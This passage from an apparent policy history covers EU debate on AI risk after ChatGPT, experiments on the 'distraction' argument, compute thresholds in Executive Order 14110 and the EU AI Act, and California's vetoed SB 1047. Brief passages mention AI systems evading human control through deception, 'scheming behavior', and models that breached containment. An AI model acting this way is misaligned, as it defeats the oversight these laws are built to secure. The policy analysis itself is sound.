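ChatGPT and the open letters also reached EU institutions. In *Post-GPT Policy* (2025), Kajava, Öhman and colleagues studied how the discussion of risk shifted around the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. Their collection has 806 documents from 2021 to 2023, 432 of them news articles and 374 policy-related, according to Aalto University's *Corpora of AI discourse 2020-2024*. They combined automated language analysis with close reading.

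Kajava and colleagues found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing resources between regions, education and AI literacy, and the effects of risks at scale. Risks at scale could become catastrophic, because a fault in one widely used model can affect everyone who relies on it. But loss of human control is not among the four themes. The theme of unequal resources treats computing power as something that some regions lack and need more of, unlike the American export controls.

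Members of the European Parliament seem to have changed their account of AI even less. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by CAIS, a German internet research centre unrelated to the Center for AI Safety, summarises a study in which Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. They found that the Parliament's narratives hardly changed, even after ChatGPT, and that its documents continued to present AI as governable through coordinated regulation.

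One likely reason is that the EU already had a bill, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. Legislators could add rules for general-purpose models without first explaining why AI needed a law. This suggests that a new policy image matters most where no legislation is under way. It also means that alarm in a country's debate is a poor guide to how much law it will produce, since the EU passed a statute even though there was more alarm in Britain.

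### The charge of distraction

Many researchers who studied the existing harms of AI thought the events of 2023 were a setback. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues answered the pause letter with a statement that asked for attention to concrete, short-term risks. In June, a *Nature* editorial called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the threat a "ghost story" that diverted attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. These critics believed that talk of extinction served the companies and took time and money away from people whom AI was already harming.

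The Bletchley summit gave critics more to object to. Most civil society groups in London that week were not invited, so they met at the British Library. In a speech at the US embassy, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

The claim about industry is partly right. A company that talks about future dangers can look responsible while it resists rules for the products it sells today, and in July the companies had helped set the terms of their own commitments. The kind of licensing Altman requested could also keep out smaller rivals. Khanal and colleagues argue that generative AI has made large technology companies more powerful in policymaking. But some executives argued against focusing on future dangers. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism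 Forum, quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who did not want speculative predictions to crowd out nearer challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of time. Hinton, meanwhile, had given up a post at Google to speak about the risks, so commercial interest cannot explain who took which side.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from current harms needs evidence that attention to one reduced attention to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that hype and fear rose together because ChatGPT attracted investment and the investment made people worry. It accepts that talk of extinction could distract if it were very abstract and explicitly played down current harms.

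The forum post found little sign that concern about existential risk had displaced attention to AI's current harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, compared with $570,000 in 2021. On 1 November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Online searches for most of the relevant topics and organisations became more common after the spring, although a simple statistical model linked interest in existential risk to less interest in copyright. The author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about catastrophe, admits that each piece of evidence is weak. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided on its August grant before the alarm began.

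### Testing the charge on newspaper readers

The best evidence comes from three online experiments in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

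Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the average effect of reading about existential threats, compared with reading nothing. The p-values, in brackets, allow for the many hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | First result | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
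| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01), Study 1 | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01), Study 1 | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (0.37), Study 2 | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (0.051), Study 2 | +0.11 (0.67) |

The last three rows don't show the consistent falls we would expect if extinction talk distracted people from immediate harms. Only the rating of impact in Study 2 points that way, but it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The headlines made participants somewhat more worried about catastrophe without making them less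 worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, at least for readers of a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a year of such coverage. It also doesn't show how officials were affected, because a participant can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas a minister who spends a day on one has a day less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

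*Is technology governance changing* (2024) compared public and policymaker attention to AI over time in the United States and found that the public's attention led policymakers' attention only when the public was discussing economic matters. Public concern about ethics had no such effect, so the government could turn to other issues while voters still worried about biased algorithms.

The evidence on elites is mixed. Of the four Bletchley roundtables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers replied that other international forums and national governments were better placed to deal with harms in those areas, and Hawes and Hall doubted that the summit had held back cooperation on them. In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues found that opinion writers emphasised short-term risks more from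 2022 onwards, the reverse of what the critics feared. Not all British legislators adopted Sunak's priorities. The House of Lords later described apocalyptic concerns as exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. A direct test of displacement would have to compare the staff, money and legislative time that governments gave to each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023.

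## Compute thresholds in American and European law, 2023–2026

In late 2023 the United States and the European Union both tied legal duties to the number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on 8 December, set it at 10²⁵. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European threshold is still in force, but developers now train models so much more efficiently that neither number reliably separates the most capable models from the rest.

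### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) gave the US Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a widely applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

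Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have these abilities. The order therefore set numerical tests, which applied until the commerce secretary defined others. They covered:

- any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations;
- any model whose training used mainly biological sequence data, such as DNA, and more than 10²³ operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with network connections of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI.

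An H100 chip can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a data centre would need about 100,000 of them to meet the third test. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The order did not explain why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. Presumably its drafters thought that a specialised model could help design a pathogen even if it was much smaller than a leading chatbot.

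Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a system's flaws. Until the government published guidance on such tests, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real events, and self-replication. Owners of large clusters had to report their location and computing power. Under another part of the section, the department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

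Section 4.2 did not require a licence or allow officials to stop a model. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which Fischer and colleagues had considered an unlikely tool for AI. Because the White House used an existing statute, it did not need a vote in Congress to impose the duty, but the next president could also cancel it without one.

The threshold was also above every publicly available model as late as September 2024, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* That month the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, which outside researchers estimated was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. The order therefore gave the government some information about companies' plans,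 but hardly any chance to learn whether the threshold picked out the right models.

### RAND and the origin of the American number

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked on technology and national security in the White House, used the same number in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, suggested special security rules for models above 10²⁶ operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had already given 10²⁶ as an example of a threshold that could define which models need regulation.

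RAND also helped write the order, as its president, Jason Matheny, said days before Biden signed it. In December 2023, Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on section 4 in particular. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz set out both accounts in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published.

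Cruz was the committee's senior Republican and a fierce opponent of the order, which he called an opportunity to spy on Americans and restrict speech. He wrote that it captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The texts support a weaker claim:

| Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners report large clusters, for example those with over 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check the identity of customers running very large computations | Owners report clusters of roughly 100,000 H100s; cloud companies would report foreign customers |
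| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must keep them secure | Developers must report what security they have |
| Independent assessors examine models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests; section 4.2 has no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | No safe harbour in section 4.2 |
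| Companies that synthesise genes must know their customers | A framework to encourage screening of customers |
| Companies must screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | The same framework to encourage screening, with a condition on federal research funding |

The White House adopted the subjects and the number Alstott had proposed but left out the assessments that would have worked rather like a licence. Alstott had proposed 10²⁶ in public, and RAND staff contributed to the order. It is a plausible inference that the order's figure came from a RAND draft, but White House officials could also have taken it from the July paper or from the companies, since Sam Altman had already mentioned a compute threshold to senators.

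Cruz also objected to RAND's connections. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe, had given RAND $16 million the previous year, largely for work on emerging technology. Cruz also said Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, though Matheny had left it in December 2023. In 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* added that Matheny, while at the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The *Examiner* conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

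These connections show that a small group with similar views had unusually good access to the drafters. Cruz also claimed that the order protected established companies from competition, but that does not fit the threshold well, because only a company able to spend well over $100 million on a single training run would have had to report a general-purpose model.

In Kingdon's terms, Alstott was a policy entrepreneur with a worked-out proposal. But the proposal does not fully fit Kingdon's prediction that a solution exists before the window opens. Researchers already knew how to measure training compute, but the known proposals to make developers answer to the government when training exceeds a specific number of operations date from 2023, after ChatGPT and the open letters had drawn politicians' attention. Specialists finished the proposal in the months between then and the president's signature.

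### Article 51 of the AI Act

The European law has a wider purpose and a stronger effect. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text as of July 2026, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators measure with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. It also poses systemic risk if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total.

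The provider can contest this presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the company must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The threshold therefore determines who must produce the evidence. For a model below it, the Commission must make the case for inclusion, and may consider other facts such as how many people and businesses use the model.

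The EU AI Act's term "systemic risk" covers more than catastrophe. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the definition, which includes significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread widely through products built on the model. The Act's introductory text mentions loss of control, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical and biological weapons, as well as discrimination and disinformation. Unlike the American order, the Act let officials concerned with catastrophe and those concerned with existing harms use the same legal category.

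The EU AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, and Article 55 requires them to evaluate the model. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will.

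A lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets it at 10²³ operations for models that can produce language, or turn text into images or video. It also says that open-source providers can be exempt from some of the basic duties, but not for models with systemic risk.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million. Biden's order did not include powers to inspect models or block their access to the market.

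### How the threshold got into the European law

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. It classed software for choosing job applicants as high-risk, for instance, but not spam filters. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of models built for a single task, and expected whoever sold a high-risk product to get the necessary information from its suppliers. The company that had trained an underlying general model only had to cooperate.

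In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute told the Commission that its proposal did not properly account for general-purpose systems such as GPT-3. Advocates had thus identified the omission before ChatGPT was released, although they had not yet proposed a compute threshold to address it. Risto Uuk, who had complained with Brandon Perry in 2019 that AI safety researchers neglected how laws get made, later co-wrote the institute's position paper for the final negotiations.

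National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, under a presidency that changes every six months. Kutterer follows the AI Act through several presidencies. Slovenia's explicitly excluded general-purpose AI in November 2021. France's brought it back in 2022 and applied some of the high-risk rules to it. Under the Czech presidency, the Council agreed in December 2022 to leave the details to a later act, which avoided a clash between governments. A developer could still have escaped the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

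The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, so it had time to react to the release. Its position placed duties on the developers of all foundation models, regardless of size, including design requirements, testing and analysis.

Gstrein and colleagues name France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's approach that autumn. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of binding rules for foundation models. France and Germany each had a young company building such models, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and feared that the law would hold these companies back. Spain held the Council presidency and had to find a compromise.

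The proposal for the EU's AI Act had two tiers, with light duties for every developer and heavier ones for developers of the most powerful models. The threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations was in a draft that Spain distributed on 7 December 2023. The negotiators reached agreement the next day, after 36 hours of talks, and Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Governments that had wanted no binding rules could accept the deal because it spared their own companies most of the burden, and Parliament could say that binding rules had survived.

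The reason for choosing 10²⁵ is less certain. Kutterer worked from a leaked copy of the draft and notes that the Commission's own proposal, which guided the deal, was not public. The Commission said that month that the threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models of the time. This suggests that the drafters chose a number that would include the American leaders and leave out Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The contrast with Washington supports this inference. Within six weeks, two governments with the same research chose thresholds a factor of ten apart, so the exact number was a political choice. The White House, which depended on the cooperation of its own companies, chose a threshold that no existing model reached.

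The change also happened differently in Europe than in the United States, with successive Council presidencies altering a single bill step by step after its introduction in 2021. ChatGPT changed how legislators saw general-purpose AI, but the bill stayed in the same institutions, and most of the drafts between 2021 and 2023 look more like ordinary bargaining than the burst of change that Baumgartner and Jones's theory would predict.

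### One model under both laws

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, fell between the two thresholds. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

One Meta training run used almost four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Meta reported using about 30.8 million hours of H100 time. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $62 million, not counting staff, failed attempts and earlier experiments. At the same price and efficiency, a run at the European threshold would cost about $16 million and one at the American threshold about $163 million.

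Under the general test in the US executive order, Meta would not have had to report the model. The order's cluster test would not have applied to the chips either. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s at once, with a combined theoretical maximum of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, less than a sixth of the order's threshold.

The EU AI Act presumes that the same model poses systemic risk. Meta can contest the presumption, but releasing the weights publicly does not exempt the model. As adopted, the Act gave providers two more years to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

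The result depends heavily on efficiency. DeepSeek's V3, another open model, was released five months after Llama 3.1. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
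| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most of DeepSeek's published tests, with less than a tenth of the training compute. The European presumption covers Llama 3.1 but not V3, the stronger model, much as a limit on parameters would have covered Gopher but not Chinchilla, which was smaller and stronger.

### Whether compute is a good trigger

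In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds on the grounds that compute is easy to estimate in advance and to check, and that a high threshold leaves out nearly all small companies and universities. They want regulators to use compute only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer examination, and to base any required safeguards on what the examination finds. Pistillo and colleagues take a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025).

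In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. ABC News quotes her as finding "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Scaling laws partly support her argument, since they predict a model's loss and not its dangerous abilities.

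Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, a safety bill that used the same 10²⁶ threshold, replied that companies had already tested the released models below the threshold for highly hazardous abilities. A regulator who wants to exempt those models only needs to set the threshold above the ones already known to be safe enough, even if compute is an inexact measure of danger. The argument was reasonable in 2024, but it gets weaker each year because new models below the threshold may be far more capable than those tested then.

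Hooker also objected that training compute leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A developer can improve a finished model by giving it tools or letting it use more computation on each answer. The European drafters addressed part of this objection by counting fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. Under the Commission's guidelines, an efficient small model made from a larger one also counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. But neither government counted the operations a model performs while answering users. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they respond, get much of their ability from this added computation.

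Others thought that thresholds covered the wrong models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told the Associated Press that the metric had emerged in good faith but was becoming obsolete, and that models with a large effect on society deserved a higher standard than exploratory ones. The AI Act partly addresses this concern, because the Commission can designate a model based on its reach. The 2023 compromise presumed that a model had a high impact once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU had access to it. Biden's order had no provision based on reach.

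The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require 10²⁶ operations. The American order would have required the developer of such a model to report to the government, but would not have stopped the work. His objection has more force against the AI Act, because the Commission can restrict a model, though only after examining it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing.

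Hooker's complaint that governments had written fixed numbers into law for a fast-changing technology is the hardest to answer. The drafters of both laws had expected this problem. The commerce secretary was supposed to update the American tests regularly, and Article 51 instructs the Commission to amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. How well these provisions answer the complaint depends on whether officials make the updates.

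### Efficiency gains and the choice of a new number

The Commission has had good reasons to revise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pressed the Commission in 2025 to raise it to relieve their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) predicted that tens of models would pass 10²⁵ within months and reported that the Commission had still made no commitment. The Commission's website describes the threshold as under review, but the law's consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10²⁵.

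The delay may have something to do with a disagreement about which way the number should move. If the threshold exists to catch models that can do certain dangerous things, it should fall as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed after t years to match a model that originally took T operations is:

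T ÷ 6ᵗ

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 216 in the three years after the December 2023 deal. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations then would take about 4.6 × 10²² now, which is below even the 10²³ that the Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model. The equivalent of the American threshold of 10²⁶ would be about 4.6 × 10²³. These figures are rough, because efficiency does not improve at the same rate for every ability or size of model. But even at a threefold annual gain, the equivalent of 10²⁵ would have fallen to about 3.7 × 10²³. Lowering the threshold to match would bring universities and small companies under rules meant for a handful of laboratories.

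On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan's figures contradict an assumption made by people who thought the threshold should follow the leading developers and catch only the most advanced models of the day. They assumed that the number would have to rise, because each generation of leading models had used more compute than the last.

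Raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ would therefore remove the presumption from some of the world's most capable models. Kaplan's statement also weakens a practical argument for thresholds, that outsiders can in principle check a developer's compute count against its hardware. Outsiders without access to the company's records had been overestimating the count. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his figures are an argument against using one training run as the test, but not against monitoring who has large clusters.

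The Commission can get around the dilemma by keeping 10²⁵ as a presumption, exempting less capable models above it, and designating dangerous ones below it. In 2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted similar advice, to adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with capability benchmarks. But officials would have to decide each exemption or designation separately, and a company may contest each decision. The numerical threshold was meant to spare officials that work.

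American legislators have mostly kept the old figure of 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than that and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that autumn used the same threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require the Energy Department to test models above it for loss of control, "scheming behavior" and use as weapons. The threshold was appealing because it would exempt ordinary commercial AI, but by Kaplan's account it would now also exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

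European officials have begun to use the powers that the threshold helps to trigger. The scientific panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, and in November the Commission's AI Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions. The office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent loss-of-control incidents, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any technical standards for general-purpose models, so companies were relying on a voluntary code of practice.

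## Organised opposition and the retreat from safety policy, 2024–2025

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In 2025, President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty, and the third international AI summit largely dropped the subject of safety. But by the end of that year, California and New York had enacted weaker laws on the same risks.

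### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and that computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

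The bill's $100 million cost test would have excluded more training runs as chips got cheaper. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $163 million at Llama 3.1's efficiency if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. If the rental price fell below about $1.23, the run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer have covered it.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. The developer had to test the model before release and could not release it if it posed an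 unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

Legislators first strengthened the bill and then weakened it. An early version exempted developers who could show before training that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer would have to train the model to find out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption in June, so every developer of a covered model had duties under the bill. It also made audits compulsory and replaced a vague instruction to "refrain" from risky releases with a clear ban.

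The August amendments weakened the bill. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's co-sponsors, Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty of perjury for false certifications. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the standard courts already apply in negligence cases. The amended bill let the attorney general sue only after critical harm had happened or become imminent, a change that Anthropic had asked for and that Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* considers the most significant.

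The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the Assembly approved the amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown over the summer even though the bill had become milder.

### Two coalitions and their temporary allies

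The bill's main supporters shared what the advocacy coalition framework calls a core belief, that government should make developers prevent catastrophes before they happen. They included the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and the scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, stated the opposing belief most clearly. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) called AI models neutral technology, like databases, and argued for "zero liability at the model layer". He wanted the law to pursue people who misuse models instead. Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations also opposed the bill.

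The August amendments were a useful test of these beliefs because they conceded details but kept the central requirement. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) explains that Anthropic had accepted from the start that frontier models would soon pose catastrophic risks. As the framework predicts, Anthropic moved to measured support, while Andreessen Horowitz and the large trade associations did not change their positions. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic still worried about the state's power to set binding rules for auditors.

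OpenAI fits the framework less well. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, it argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, an objection to state regulation that was consistent with Altman's earlier request. But in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Either OpenAI changed sides on a central question within two years, or the 2023 request never expressed a core belief. The framework allows for such a change after an outside shock, and Trump's election may have been one.

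Both sides also had allies who cared mainly about something else. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, co-sponsored the bill and contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. More than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said some of them dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill, replies that a later open letter from actors showed a more specific interest in existential risk. The registered opponents in June included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply equipment for roadworks. Neither had an obvious interest in frontier models, and they probably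 joined because they generally disliked new business liability.

Party affiliation explained little of the split over California's SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, both Democrats in Congress, opposed the bill, which a Democratic legislature passed, while Elon Musk supported it. Lofgren wanted legislators to address demonstrated harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, much as critics of the Bletchley summit had. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also found that the split did not follow traditional lines, though its table wrongly lists OpenAI as a supporter.

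### Regulatory capture and the limits on mathematics

Opponents often accused the bill's supporters of regulatory capture, claiming that large companies wanted rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Midha said companies with "armies of lawyers" would shape the definition of training costs to suit themselves. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told legislators that the bill would entrench the largest developers.

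The companies' own positions count against the charge that the bill would benefit them by keeping competitors out. Three of the supposed beneficiaries, OpenAI, Google and Meta, lobbied against the bill, which placed no duties on a start-up unless it spent $100 million on one model or $10 million on fine-tuning one. Astral Codex Ten argues that their opposition proved the charge "exactly wrong", which goes a little too far, because a company may oppose a rule for its immediate cost and still benefit later if the rule keeps competitors out. Anthropic also influenced the text, but the change it obtained weakened enforcement for every developer, including its rivals.

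Another slogan, common on social media, was that the bill would regulate or even ban mathematics. The bill's threshold did count additions and multiplications, but it only determined which developers had to take precautions, and no one was forbidden to exceed it. Midha argued more carefully that the number of training operations is like the amount of steel in a car, which is a poor guide to what the car can do, and that better algorithms would let smaller models match the large ones. This is a good reason to think the threshold would become outdated. It does not support his conclusion that the threshold would soon cover many start-ups, because developers who need fewer operations are more likely to stay below it. Falling chip prices would also have taken more models below the $100 million limit.

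Midha's interviewer claimed that an Apple G4 computer from the 1990s would have been a national security threat by the bill's standards. A G4 performed a few billion operations a second, so it would have needed roughly a billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

These arguments did not persuade most voters, though opponents needed to convince only the governor. In a poll with neutral wording agreed by both sides, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25, according to Astral Codex Ten.

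### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, he said, and was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that a state had no role in such matters.

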